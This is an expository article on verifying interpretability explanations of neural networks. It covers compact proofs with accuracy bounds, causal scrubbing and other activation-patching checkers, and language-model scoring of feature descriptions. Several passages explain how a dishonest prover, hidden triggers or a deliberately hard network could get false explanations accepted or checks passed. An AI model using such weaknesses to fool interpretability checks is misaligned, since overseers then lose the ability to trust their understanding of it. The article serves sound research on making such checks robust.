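Suppose a network's score for the right answer is the sum of two parts, f and g, which both depend on a setting y. When y is 0, the lowest value of f is 5 and the lowest value of g is −5. When y is 1, these two values are swapped, so the total is never below 0. A program that bounds the two parts separately gets −5 for each, or −10 in total, because it adds lowest values that occur at different values of y.

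An explanation can help by supplying a guess, h, at how f depends on y. The program finds the lowest value of h + g and the lowest value of f − h, and adds the two. If the guess is right (5 when y is 0, −5 when y is 1), both lowest values are 0, so the bound is 0, which is exact. If the guess is backwards, both are −10 and the bound is −20. This is still a true lower bound, because f + g equals (h + g) + (f − h) whatever h is, and a sum can't be lower than the sum of its parts' lowest values.

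Gross and colleagues prove their version of this for any h. Elsewhere in their proofs, the explanation supplies a table of gaps that sets how far the other numbers in a sequence must be below the largest before the program may treat them alike. The theorem holds for every such table, and a poor table only reduces the number of sequences the program certifies.

The user turns the bound into a checker by picking a threshold and accepting the claim if the bound reaches it. The soundness error is then zero, even against provers with unlimited computing power. The checker uses no randomness, so the prover has nothing to predict and needn't commit to anything in advance. Retries don't weaken soundness either, because a prover that submits a million explanations and keeps the best one still ends up with a true lower bound. Completeness suffers, however, because the checker rejects a true claim whenever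 the explanation isn't good enough to prove it.

This guarantee has two gaps. In the March 2025 interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that the programs are ordinary machine-learning code and the arguments for their validity are on paper, although a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof) could handle them. A mistake in one of these arguments would break soundness for every network. The second gap is that the theorems are about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but leave it to future work. Until then, a prover who also trained the network could in principle try to exploit the rounding.

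As with any proof outline, soundness covers only the accuracy figure, not the explanation's account of the mechanism. A prover could attach any explanation to a program that runs the model on every input, and the bound would be exact because the program never uses the explanation. If the program uses only part of the explanation, the rest could be wrong and the bound would still hold.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

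The networks in the main experiment take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each is a transformer with a single attention head and none of the further layers found in larger models. The head assigns a weight to each of the four positions and passes on a mix of their information in those proportions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, which on average were right on 99.92 percent of sequences.

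Inspecting one network suggested a simple explanation of how it works, and summary statistics confirmed it for the other 150. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head have little effect on the output.

Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this account into 102 proof strategies. Brute force, which runs all 16.8 million sequences, uses none of it. The next strategy uses only the fact that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simplified versions, which keep the largest number and the last one and contain at most one other value. That leaves about 87,000 combinations of three numbers to check, in a few arrangements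 each. (A cruder argument fails completely. Attention is a weighted average, so the worst case puts all the weight on a wrong number, and the bound is 0 percent.)

The other hundred strategies loop over pairs of numbers rather than triples, treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, and bound the remaining parts separately. Some also approximate the attention scores by their main pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to.

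| Strategy | Estimated operations | Proven accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Loop over three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Loop over pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, attention scores approximated | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Pairs, cheapest bounds on attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The averaging trick uses h as above, set to an average, and omitting the trick halves the bound. A particularly crude bound on the direct path certified 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, or about three in a million. The method in the last row of the table takes no less computation than the one in the third row at this size, since its advantage appears only with larger networks and a larger range of numbers.

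The method scales well to longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks, on sequences of up to 20 numbers. Running every sequence of 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The loop over three numbers took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

Random sampling measures average accuracy better than any of the shorter proofs, since 1,000 random sequences can distinguish 99.92 percent accuracy from 99 percent fairly reliably. When Filan raised statistical guarantees of this kind, Gross agreed that a proof is meant to handle the edge cases a sample would miss.

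The proof works by certifying particular inputs. With the 95.3 percent bound, the network is right on every one of the 16 million or so certified sequences, so a hidden trigger could only be among the other 790,000. The network gets about 13,000 of those wrong, and the proof was too crude to certify the rest. Because the proof works group by group, a user can also reweight the groups, for instance to reflect the inputs an attacker might choose. Gross warned that reweighting could make the bound much worse.

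### Small errors that add up

The bounds drop steeply because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of many small effects. Suppose a score is the sum of three large weights and 100 small ones of size 0.02, each multiplied by an input of +1 or −1. If the inputs are random, the small terms mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.2 in either direction (0.02 times the square root of 100). In the worst case, they all have the same sign and contribute 2.0.

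Suppose the large weights add up to 1.8, their inputs are all +1, and the right answer needs a positive score. If the small inputs are chosen at random, the score is zero or less with probability about 6 in 10²³. But 1.8 − 2.0 is negative, so a proof that uses only the sizes of the weights has to count the whole group as wrong.

If the 100 inputs in this example are independent, there is a better proof, which uses a standard inequality from probability theory to show that the chance of failure is below 3 in 10¹⁸. In a deep network, however, the inputs to one layer are the outputs of the layer before, so the proof would also have to show that their errors don't reinforce one another. Suppose each unit takes 100 inputs with weights of size 0.02, and each input has an unexplained error of size e. The error in the next layer is typically about 0.2e but could be as large as 2e. After five layers,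 the typical error is about 0.0003e and the worst case is 32e.

Gross and colleagues ran into what they call compounding structureless errors even in a network with one attention head. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Removing the main patterns from each matrix left what looks like noise, and they needed to bound how much this noise could shift one number's score relative to another's. They tried several methods of doing this on one network. The shift can be compared with the score's increase of about 7 from one number to the next.

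| How to bound the leftover noise | Largest possible shift | Equivalent in steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best method that avoids multiplying all four | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound how far each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Pass over each matrix once, combining row differences | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

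The last bound is useless because the numbers only go up to 63. All five bounds hold for the same noise, and they differ only because the program computes more for some than for others.

Filan asked why anyone would avoid multiplying four matrices, since it takes little computation. Gross replied that larger networks have non-linear layers between the matrices. A proof then has to consider all the ways these layers might interact, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors in a network don't compound. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, though this would give up the guarantee.

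Another option is to change the network. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress noise that has no function. Noise from components that are important elsewhere in the network is harder to deal with, because retraining can't simply set those components to zero.

### Modular addition, groups and language models

Gross has since worked with other researchers on two more toy tasks, which he described to Filan. In one, modular addition, the network adds two numbers and takes the remainder, as on a clock face. Unlike the networks in the first paper, these networks have a non-linear layer. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in that layer acts like one of the narrow boxes used to approximate the area under a curve, so together the neurons approximate an integral. Because the task is symmetric, the proof only has to show that this approximate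 integral is positive.

For this layer, the computation needed for checking grows roughly with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, while brute force would need their product. The bounds are fairly loose. Gross attributed this to the researchers not knowing why the errors of the individual boxes cancel as well as they do.

Wilson Wu and colleagues did the same for group operations, a family of algebraic operations that includes modular addition. Their proof starts from an idealised version of the weights, for which symmetry guarantees the right answer, and then bounds how far the real weights differ from it. The first part takes almost no work, and Gross said that essentially all of the proof deals with error terms. The techniques for bounding these terms carried over from the first paper, although he had worried that they were specific to finding the largest number.

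The most ambitious extension was four weeks old at the time of the interview and aimed at small language models. It starts from a crosscoder, a wide, shallow network trained to reconstruct the activations of all a model's layers from a small number of active features. The proof would treat the crosscoder as a perfect description of the model and then bound how far the model departs from it. To avoid working through every input, it would check each pair of features for interactions. This would take as much compute as running the model once, multiplied by the square of the number of features.

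Gross expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points. He also acknowledged that the method might save no computation over brute force. His team planned to use the calculation mainly to find the features whose interactions would add most to the error, which would show where the crosscoder is incomplete as an explanation.

### What no fast verifier can do

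Better explanations can't remove the difficulty for every network, because some questions about networks are as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. No one knows a method that is fast on all formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A small network can compute such a formula. Its inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, and its units output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. The network computes "not a" as 1 − a, and "a or b or c" as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 0 only when all three are 0. If the formula requires m such conditions to hold, a final unit adds their values and subtracts m − 1, so it outputs 1 only if every condition holds. The claim "this network never outputs 1" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that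 quickly and correctly decided every claim of this form would therefore solve satisfiability.

Computing exact accuracy is even harder, because it amounts to counting the solutions. Random sampling easily estimates accuracy to within a percentage point, but it is hard to be certain that there are no exceptions, or to know exactly how many there are.

Certified explanations of single predictions have the same problem. A set of input features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. Checking even one set is as hard as the formula problem, because the empty set is sufficient only if the network gives the same answer on every input. Most users also want the set to be small. A program can find a set with no unnecessary features by starting with all of them and dropping each one in turn if the rest remain sufficient. This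 takes one check per feature, but each check may be intractable, and the result may not be the smallest sufficient set.

To confirm that a sufficient set of at most ten features exists, a verifier has to establish that some such set fixes the network's output for every setting of the remaining features. For networks in general, this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is strictly larger than NP, the class that contains satisfiability. A prover can supply the set, but the verifier still has to check that it is sufficient. If the prover also claims that no smaller set exists, the verifier has to check that too, which is a second hard problem.

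These results concern the worst case over all networks, and training doesn't usually produce a network that encodes a hard logical formula. The networks that find the largest number have enough structure for a quick proof. But a hostile developer could build a hard formula into a network on purpose. A sound verifier would still return a true bound, though the bound might be too weak to use. An honest developer whose network happened to be hard to analyse would get the same result.

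### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues argue that difficulty in proving things about a network reflects difficulty in understanding it, so the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound measure how good an explanation is. They don't claim to have solved the problem of scale. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of grading interpretability.

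An explanation is judged by both the length of its proof and the tightness of the bound. One that amounts to "the whole network does it" gives a tight bound, but its proof is as long as brute force. "It computes the largest number" is short, but a proof still has to connect it to the actual weights. As an example of a score that is harder to trust, Gross cites an early OpenAI project in which one language model labelled another's neurons and it was hard to tell how accurate the labels were. If a model produced a proof instead, anyone could grade it by its length and its bound. The time spent finding the proof doesn't count toward the grade, which suits a setting with a powerful prover and a weak verifier.

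Some evidence suggests that the measures track understanding. Gross and colleagues count about 2³⁰ free parameters of the network's behaviour left unexplained by brute force, compared with 2¹⁴ for the loop over three numbers and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the shorter proofs. Tightness also depends on faithfulness. Some strategies assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern, and their bounds were higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely. In the group of strategies with the clearest trend, closeness of fit explained about 41 percent of the variation between networks.

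Across all strategies, however, more understanding went with worse bounds, because the strategies that used more of the explanation were also shorter and cruder. Comparing two explanations by their bounds is therefore fair only if the proofs are of similar length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still regard compact proofs as promising, because such proofs take account of many of the explanatory virtues in their framework.

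A short proof may also fail to give readers the understanding they want. Gross and colleagues noticed that attention rises almost linearly with the size of the number, which is probably the first thing a person would want to know. Their proofs didn't need this fact, and they remark that an automated search for short proofs could not be expected to supply it. They also say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. If a system trained to produce short, tight proofs succeeded, its bounds would be true, but people might learn little from reading the proofs.

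Choosing a theorem to prove is hard for large models, because no one has a formal definition of safe behaviour. Gross suggested starting with a weak stand-in, such as "a second model, shown the output, judges it safe". He argued that a sufficiently short proof would show why the outputs pass, and so whether they pass for a good reason. The theorem itself would establish only that the second model judges the outputs safe, so the guarantee would depend on someone reading the proof well.

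Gross told Filan that existing interpretability work does badly when judged strictly by this measure, and that most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these two cases the same" would probably leave no useful bound on a large model. He did not expect proofs about the models that companies deploy to go beyond running the model on every input and merging a few nearly identical cases. He saw a better chance where the stakes are extremely high and developers are willing to change the model until it fits the explanation. He knew of no fundamental obstacle there, but expected it to take a lot of work.

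## Checkers that replace activations and measure the effect

Most interpretability researchers test explanations without worst-case estimates, which make proven bounds loose. They overwrite some of a network's activations, run the network and measure how much its behaviour changes. This is practical on models far too large for a proof. But the result holds only for the replacements they tried, and a false explanation passes if those replacements leave the measured behaviour unchanged.

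### What to put in an activation's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero, to their average over the data, or to the values they took on another, randomly chosen input. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for the last option, which it calls resampling. Zero and the average may be values that the rest of the network never receives in normal use, so they can change the output for reasons unrelated to the claim.

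They can also hide a component that matters. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes a hypothetical model that normally relies on modules 1 and 2 but has learned to fall back on module 3 when module 2 switches off. Setting module 2 to zero triggers the fallback, so performance barely drops and the checker accepts the false claim that module 2 is irrelevant. If the checker instead replaces module 2's activation with one from another input, module 2 still appears to be working but supplies the wrong information, so performance drops and the checker rejects the claim.

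The result also depends on the direction of the test. A checker can corrupt one component in a normal run and see whether the behaviour breaks, or restore one component in a corrupted run and see whether the behaviour returns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when several components in series must all work, corrupting finds all of them and restoring finds only the output. If either of two components is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring either brings the behaviour back. A prover who picks the direction therefore has some control over which components look important.

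### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing derives the replacements from the explanation. The prover supplies a hypothesis with three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a map from each node of the simpler graph to a node of the network. If two inputs give a node of the simpler graph the same value, the checker treats them as interchangeable at the matching node of the network.

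Suppose a network reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks the second number in the same way, D checks whether at least one of these conditions holds, and C doesn't matter. One run goes as follows:

1. Draw a reference input and its label, say (5, 6, 7), labelled true.
2. D should behave alike on all inputs whose first or second number is above 3. Draw another of these, say (8, 0, 4), and build D's activation for that input.
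3. In (8, 0, 4), only the first number is above 3. Take A's activation from an input whose first number is above 3, and B's from an input whose second number isn't.
4. When computing A, take the second and third numbers from a random input, since only the first should matter. Treat B the same way.
5. Take C's activation from a random input.
6. Finish the run and compare the prediction with the label of (5, 6, 7).

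If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should leave the average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) unchanged. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered, (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model), where L_model is the loss of the untouched network, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the labels are randomly reassigned. A hypothesis scores 100 percent if its replacements don't change the loss.

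Redwood Research applied the method to induction heads, which lead a model to expect B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. A simple account of these heads recovered only 35 percent of the loss in a two-layer language model. Allowing the heads to compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and to use some further paths raised this to 86 percent. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote that negative results like these had led the team to abandon interpretability. In his view, the test makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. Another researcher replied that accounts of modular addition had done quite well on the test.

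### A score of 72 percent that loses to a constant guess

The other test case was a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Under the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains as many opening brackets as closing ones, and a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The hypothesis recovered 88 percent of the loss when it included an account of where the first two heads get their information, 84 percent when it included one for the third head instead, and 72 percent when it included both.

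That 72 percent corresponds to a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the network itself and 4.30 for shuffled labels. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced. A program that ignores the string and always predicts a 26 percent chance that it is balanced has a loss of 0.573, so it would recover 87 percent on the same scale.

Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat because the network is very confident, and shuffling makes it confidently wrong on about 39 percent of strings. The same confidence also lowers the scrubbed network's score. The scrubbed network still gets 82 percent of strings right, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis does capture something. But a checker needs a threshold, and a threshold of 80 percent on the score relative to shuffled labels would pass the constant guess and fail the hypothesis.

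A wrong feature can also score well if it correlates with the right one. An early version of the bracket hypothesis omitted the check on the first bracket and recovered 88 percent of the loss. Adding the check raised this to 93 percent, but the first score alone did not indicate what was missing.

### False hypotheses that score 100 percent

Other researchers checked which false hypotheses pass causal scrubbing, using small artificial graphs whose workings they knew exactly. One graph adds four digits from left to right. They tested all 24 orders of addition as hypotheses, with 10,000 samples for each, and causal scrubbing separated the true hypotheses from the false ones. The true order had a scrubbed loss of zero, as did the order that only swaps the first two digits, which describes the same computation. The losses of the other orders rose with the number of additions they got wrong, and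 shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

Measuring the average loss recovered fails when errors cancel. Suppose a network has a loss of 2 on every input, and shuffling the labels raises the average loss to 6. A false hypothesis permits an activation swap that raises the loss to 3 on half the inputs and lowers it to 1 on the other half. The average loss is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100 percent, of the loss, even though the swap changed the loss on every input.

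Another of the artificial graphs behaves like this. It adds three digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1, and mistakenly adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, cuts it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 the other quarter. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100 percent. This kind of cancellation needs a network that makes mistakes, because a loss of zero can't fall. In language models the loss has plenty of room to fall, since none of them predicts the next word perfectly.

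A false hypothesis can even make the network look better than it is. In an example from the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, the input is a number and a mode, easy or hard, and the task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that the network can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1; in hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The network guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, which scores 0, and it averages 0.25 points overall.

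The false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing then treats a hard input whose correct answer is 1 as interchangeable with an easy input on which the network guesses 1. Half the replacements for hard inputs are easy inputs chosen this way, and each earns 10 points. The average rises to about 2.6 points, ten times the network's actual average. A prover could use such a surplus to hide an omission elsewhere that lowers the score.

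All of these false hypotheses would pass every time. The checker uses random draws only to estimate an average, so when the average is misleading, more draws only make the estimate more precise. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee rejection of false hypotheses, and regards an accepted explanation as an argument that later arguments may overturn.

### Vague hypotheses and redrawn networks

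One of the artificial graphs compares two digits from 1 to 9, a and b, by checking whether 1/a is less than 1/b. The hypothesis that the graph checks whether a is greater than b passed with a loss of zero. The two checks agree on all positive numbers, but for a = −1 and b = 1 only the first is true.

Whether this is a false acceptance depends on the claim. The hypothesis used one node for the whole comparison, so it covered what that part of the network computes on the data but not how. With more nodes, causal scrubbing can tell algorithms apart. If a hypothesis divides a sorting method such as quicksort into steps and matches each to part of the network, it should fail on a network that uses mergesort, because swapping activations at the intermediate steps would disrupt the result. However, the prover decides how many steps to specify, and a hypothesis with fewer steps has fewer ways to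 fail.

The prover can also redraw the network as any graph that gives the same outputs on the data, which is useful for splitting a component into two or separating a signal from noise. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the method, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. In the extreme case, a prover could replace the network's graph with a table of inputs and outputs. The hypothesis "it looks the answer up in a table" would then recover all of the loss without explaining anything about the weights. A checker could prevent this by fixing the graph in advance, but it would also reject honest explanations that need a different one.

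### Comparing outputs input by input

A checker can catch cancellation by comparing the scrubbed network's output with the original output on each input and averaging the sizes of the differences. In the graph that adds 2 by mistake, the false hypothesis changes the output by 2 in half the runs, so the average difference is 1 instead of 0 and a strict checker rejects the hypothesis. It also rejects the hypothesis in the hash example, because scrubbing turns many "I don't know" answers into guesses.

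Redwood Research preferred comparing average loss to comparing outputs on each input because networks are noisy. A single neuron may store two rarely active features, each of which sometimes disturbs the other. An explainer may reasonably treat the disturbance as noise and replace it with its value on other, randomly chosen inputs. This keeps the average loss about right but changes individual outputs, so an input-by-input comparison could reject an otherwise correct explanation. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix points out that such a comparison would even require explaining the outputs of an untrained network with random weights.

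However, what looks like noise on one set of inputs may matter on another. For example, a leftover memorised rule could have no net effect on the test data and still cause mistakes elsewhere. A checker meant to catch dangerous behaviour might be right to reject an explanation that omits such a rule.

Even with this repair, the check can miss components that cancel each other out on the same input. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three components, which compute sin x, sin x and −sin x. The hypothesis that only the first component matters omits two active ones. Causal scrubbing draws one random input, z, for all the supposedly unimportant components that feed the same node, so the other two contribute sin z − sin z = 0 and the output always matches the original exactly. Drawing a separate random input for each component would expose the omission.

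### Letting an adversary add detail

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix also proposes a fix, based largely on ideas from the Alignment Research Center. An adversary may add details to the prover's hypothesis, and the checker then permits a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the addition allow it. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

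In the hash example, the adversary adds the claim that the mode matters. The checker then uses hard inputs to replace only other hard inputs, the network again outputs "I don't know", and the average falls from 2.6 points to 0.25.

An adversary can also restore correlations that the hypothesis leaves out. If a hypothesis splits one source of noise into two equal halves and resamples them separately, the halves partly cancel and the variance of the noise drops by half. Something similar probably happened in the bracket experiment, where one hypothesis recovered 77 percent of the loss and a more specific version recovered 84 percent. The more specific version permitted more swaps, so it should have done no better, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified.

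The repair catches some cancellation between inputs. For example, one artificial network receives two bits and always outputs the first, though the correct answer is their XOR. It is wrong exactly when the second bit is 1, for a loss of 0.5. Under the false hypothesis that only the second bit matters, the checker randomizes the first bit, and the loss is still 0.5. An adversary can add to the hypothesis that the first bit matters when the second is 1. The network is then always wrong when the second bit is 1 and wrong half the time when it is 0, so the loss rises to 0.75.

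But no detail the adversary adds can expose the graph that adds 2 by mistake, because inputs that remain interchangeable can replace each other in both directions. Each swap from −1 to 1 raises the error to 4, but the reverse swap is equally likely and lowers it to 0.

The repair also works only if the adversary can find the missing detail. According to the appendix, there is probably no efficient checker that rejects every false explanation, because the problem is probably NP-hard, and so at least as hard as the satisfiability problem that limits proofs. The appendix also leaves open what to do when the adversary wants to redraw the network in a way incompatible with the prover's graph. The Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

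### Taking the worst permitted swap

A stricter checker picks, for each input, the permitted replacement that causes the largest error. In the graph that adds 2 by mistake, the checker always replaces −1 with 1 and leaves 1 unchanged. Half the inputs then have an error of 4 and half have an error of 2, so the average error rises from 2 to 3, which exposes the false hypothesis.

This checker may reject a nearly true hypothesis because of harmless noise. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses this problem for explanations that divide a network into parts, only some of which matter on a given input. As in the worst-case proofs, many small effects that normally cancel can add up. An adversary who can choose which unimportant parts to remove will remove those with negative noise and keep those with positive noise. An adversary adding details to a hypothesis can do much the same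 by restoring only the small effects that push the score in one direction.

The paper proposes penalising only systematic defects, where removing the same parts changes the output on many inputs. Noise usually differs from input to input, so removing parts chosen for one input has little effect on the others. Hypotheses that omit only random noise therefore avoid the penalty. But a false hypothesis may also avoid it if it fails only on rare inputs, such as those containing a hidden trigger, because those failures hardly affect the average.

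A less demanding test looks for the worst cases in a large sample. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published circuits. Their tasks are the John-and-Mary task, completing a range of years with a later year, and predicting the next parameter name in code documentation. For each task, the paper pairs each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. It then measures the KL divergence between the network's next-word probabilities and the circuit's for each pair.

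| Circuit | Mean gap | 99th percentile | Largest gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Parameter name | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

If the network is nearly certain of a word, a gap of 5.15 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.6 percent (assuming the usual natural logarithms). A gap of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million. The John-and-Mary circuit did worst on sentences with romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because other parts of the network become active on those sentences. Seven of the ten worst cases for parameter names used the same corrupted input, a piece of code with a parameter called "file".

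These figures are partly due to the test being harder than the one the circuits originally passed. In the earlier test, corrupted sentences differed from the uncorrupted ones only in the names, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and the place change. The largest gap in a sample is only a lower bound, and a deliberate search might find a larger one. The John-and-Mary data contained eight objects, and the circuit might do worse on others.

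The later-year circuit shows how a worst-case threshold can be too strict. Its largest gaps occurred where the original sentence allowed only a few answers (years after '94, for example) and the corrupted sentence allowed nearly all of them. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the network's. A checker that rejected any circuit with a gap above 5 would reject this one, although the circuit may be good enough for a claim about the network's top answer.

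### Several circuits with the same score

As with the 85 XOR circuits, more than one circuit may match the network on every input. In a simpler example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network's input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuit containing only A reproduces the network perfectly when B is fixed at 0, and so does the circuit containing only B when A is fixed at 0. Both circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't decide between them.

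Setting single nodes by hand does help. With an input of 1, forcing A to 0 leaves the network's output at 1, because B still works, but the output of the A-only circuit drops to 0. With an input of 0, forcing A to 1 changes the network's output to 1 but doesn't change the B-only circuit's output. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under every such change.

A more thorough version removes any set of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the network, and requires their results to stay close. Researchers call this criterion completeness, but it is unrelated to completeness in interactive proofs. It rejects the A-only circuit, since removing A leaves that circuit empty while the network still works through B. But a circuit with 30 components has about a billion subsets to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that a circuit can't always be complete, faithful and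 minimal at once.

Tests that start from a candidate algorithm patch the activations that supposedly hold one of its variables and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues found the other 159 XOR accounts with tests of this kind. Patching along a direction that mixes several units can create a misleading result. Suppose a network's output is c + 2b, where c equals the input x (1 or −1) and b is always 0. Another unit, a, also equals x but does not affect the output. A prover claims that the direction running equally along a and b carries x to the output. To test this on x = 1, the checker shifts the activations along that direction until they match those for x = −1. This moves (a, b) from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and the output from 1 to −1, as the prover predicted. But in normal operation x reaches the output only through c, and patching a or b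 alone does nothing. Causal scrubbing would also accept the claim if it used one random input for everything outside the chosen direction, because the errors would cancel exactly.

Differences between circuits may sometimes be harmless. Some researchers varied the input statistics on a fixed task and found circuits that look different but carry out the same computation. Mahale tested the circuits behind the conflicting statements about GPT-2 small and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Mahale also cites work showing that two common ablation scores can rise without any change in the predictions or the explanations, which a dishonest prover could exploit.

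In other cases, the network itself has more than one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes networks trained on modular addition that learn quite different algorithms after small changes to the training settings, and others that run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. If a network runs parallel copies, two circuits could each correctly explain part of what it does, and a checker that accepted only one would reject a true explanation.

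## Checkers that score descriptions written in words

A program can apply a circuit hypothesis to a network directly, because the hypothesis lists which components to keep and which to overwrite. A description in words must first be turned into predictions that a program can compare with the network's activations. Most checkers use a second language model to do this. Soundness then depends on how that model interprets the description and on what other information it has when it makes its predictions.

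### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known test, simulation scoring, in 2023. One language model reads texts on which a neuron is strongly active and writes a description of what they have in common. A second model, the simulator, uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of test texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Differences in scale or offset don't affect the score, so if the real activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0, predictions of 1, 1, 3 and 1 score 1.

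Researchers also apply such tests to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Paulo and colleagues later added two simpler tests. In detection, the reader sees a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the reader judges whether those tokens fit the description. A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy, the average of the reader's accuracy on active examples and its accuracy on inactive ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

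A high score shows only that a description predicts activations on the test texts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from Bills and colleagues that the test can't separate what a neuron responds to from something merely correlated with it. For example, if every long sentence in a test set comes from a legal contract, "long sentences" and "contracts" will score about the same.

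Another problem is that random samples often miss rare features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 percent chance of never activating it. A description that mentions only Socrates would then pass, as would a description of almost anything else that is rare. Testers therefore add texts known to activate the feature, but how they select and present these texts can reveal the answer.

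### Good scores with no description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring such features. The software cuts each active example to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3 percent of active examples. It then marks the tokens with high activations, which almost always include the middle one. In the inactive examples, it marks tokens chosen at random, but it restarts the random-number generator from the same seed each time and almost never picks the middle one. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked is therefore nearly always right, without using the description or the text.

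| Test | Model that reads the description | Rule that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 features of GPT-2 small | 0.838 | 0.979 |
| Simulation, 400 neurons from OpenAI's release | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Simulation, 49 features, text cut at random places | 0.331 | 0.015 |

The first row gives balanced accuracy and the other two give correlations. In the second row, the rule predicts activity on the first five texts for each neuron, because OpenAI's files list the most strongly activating texts first.

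Both comparisons need some caution. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and inferred which version Neuronpedia ran. The middle-token rule still scores 0.880 if the marks in the inactive examples instead fall uniformly at random. Chen also devised the rule for OpenAI's neurons after seeing the data, which favours the rule.

Scorers don't necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. Each language model had about 16 items on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and the models rarely followed the rule there. But a scorer trained on such data can learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's snippets, then trained the same design without descriptions, and the second version reached 83 percent of the first one's score. A checker of this kind with a threshold at 80 percent of its usual score would typically accept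 any description, including a blank one.

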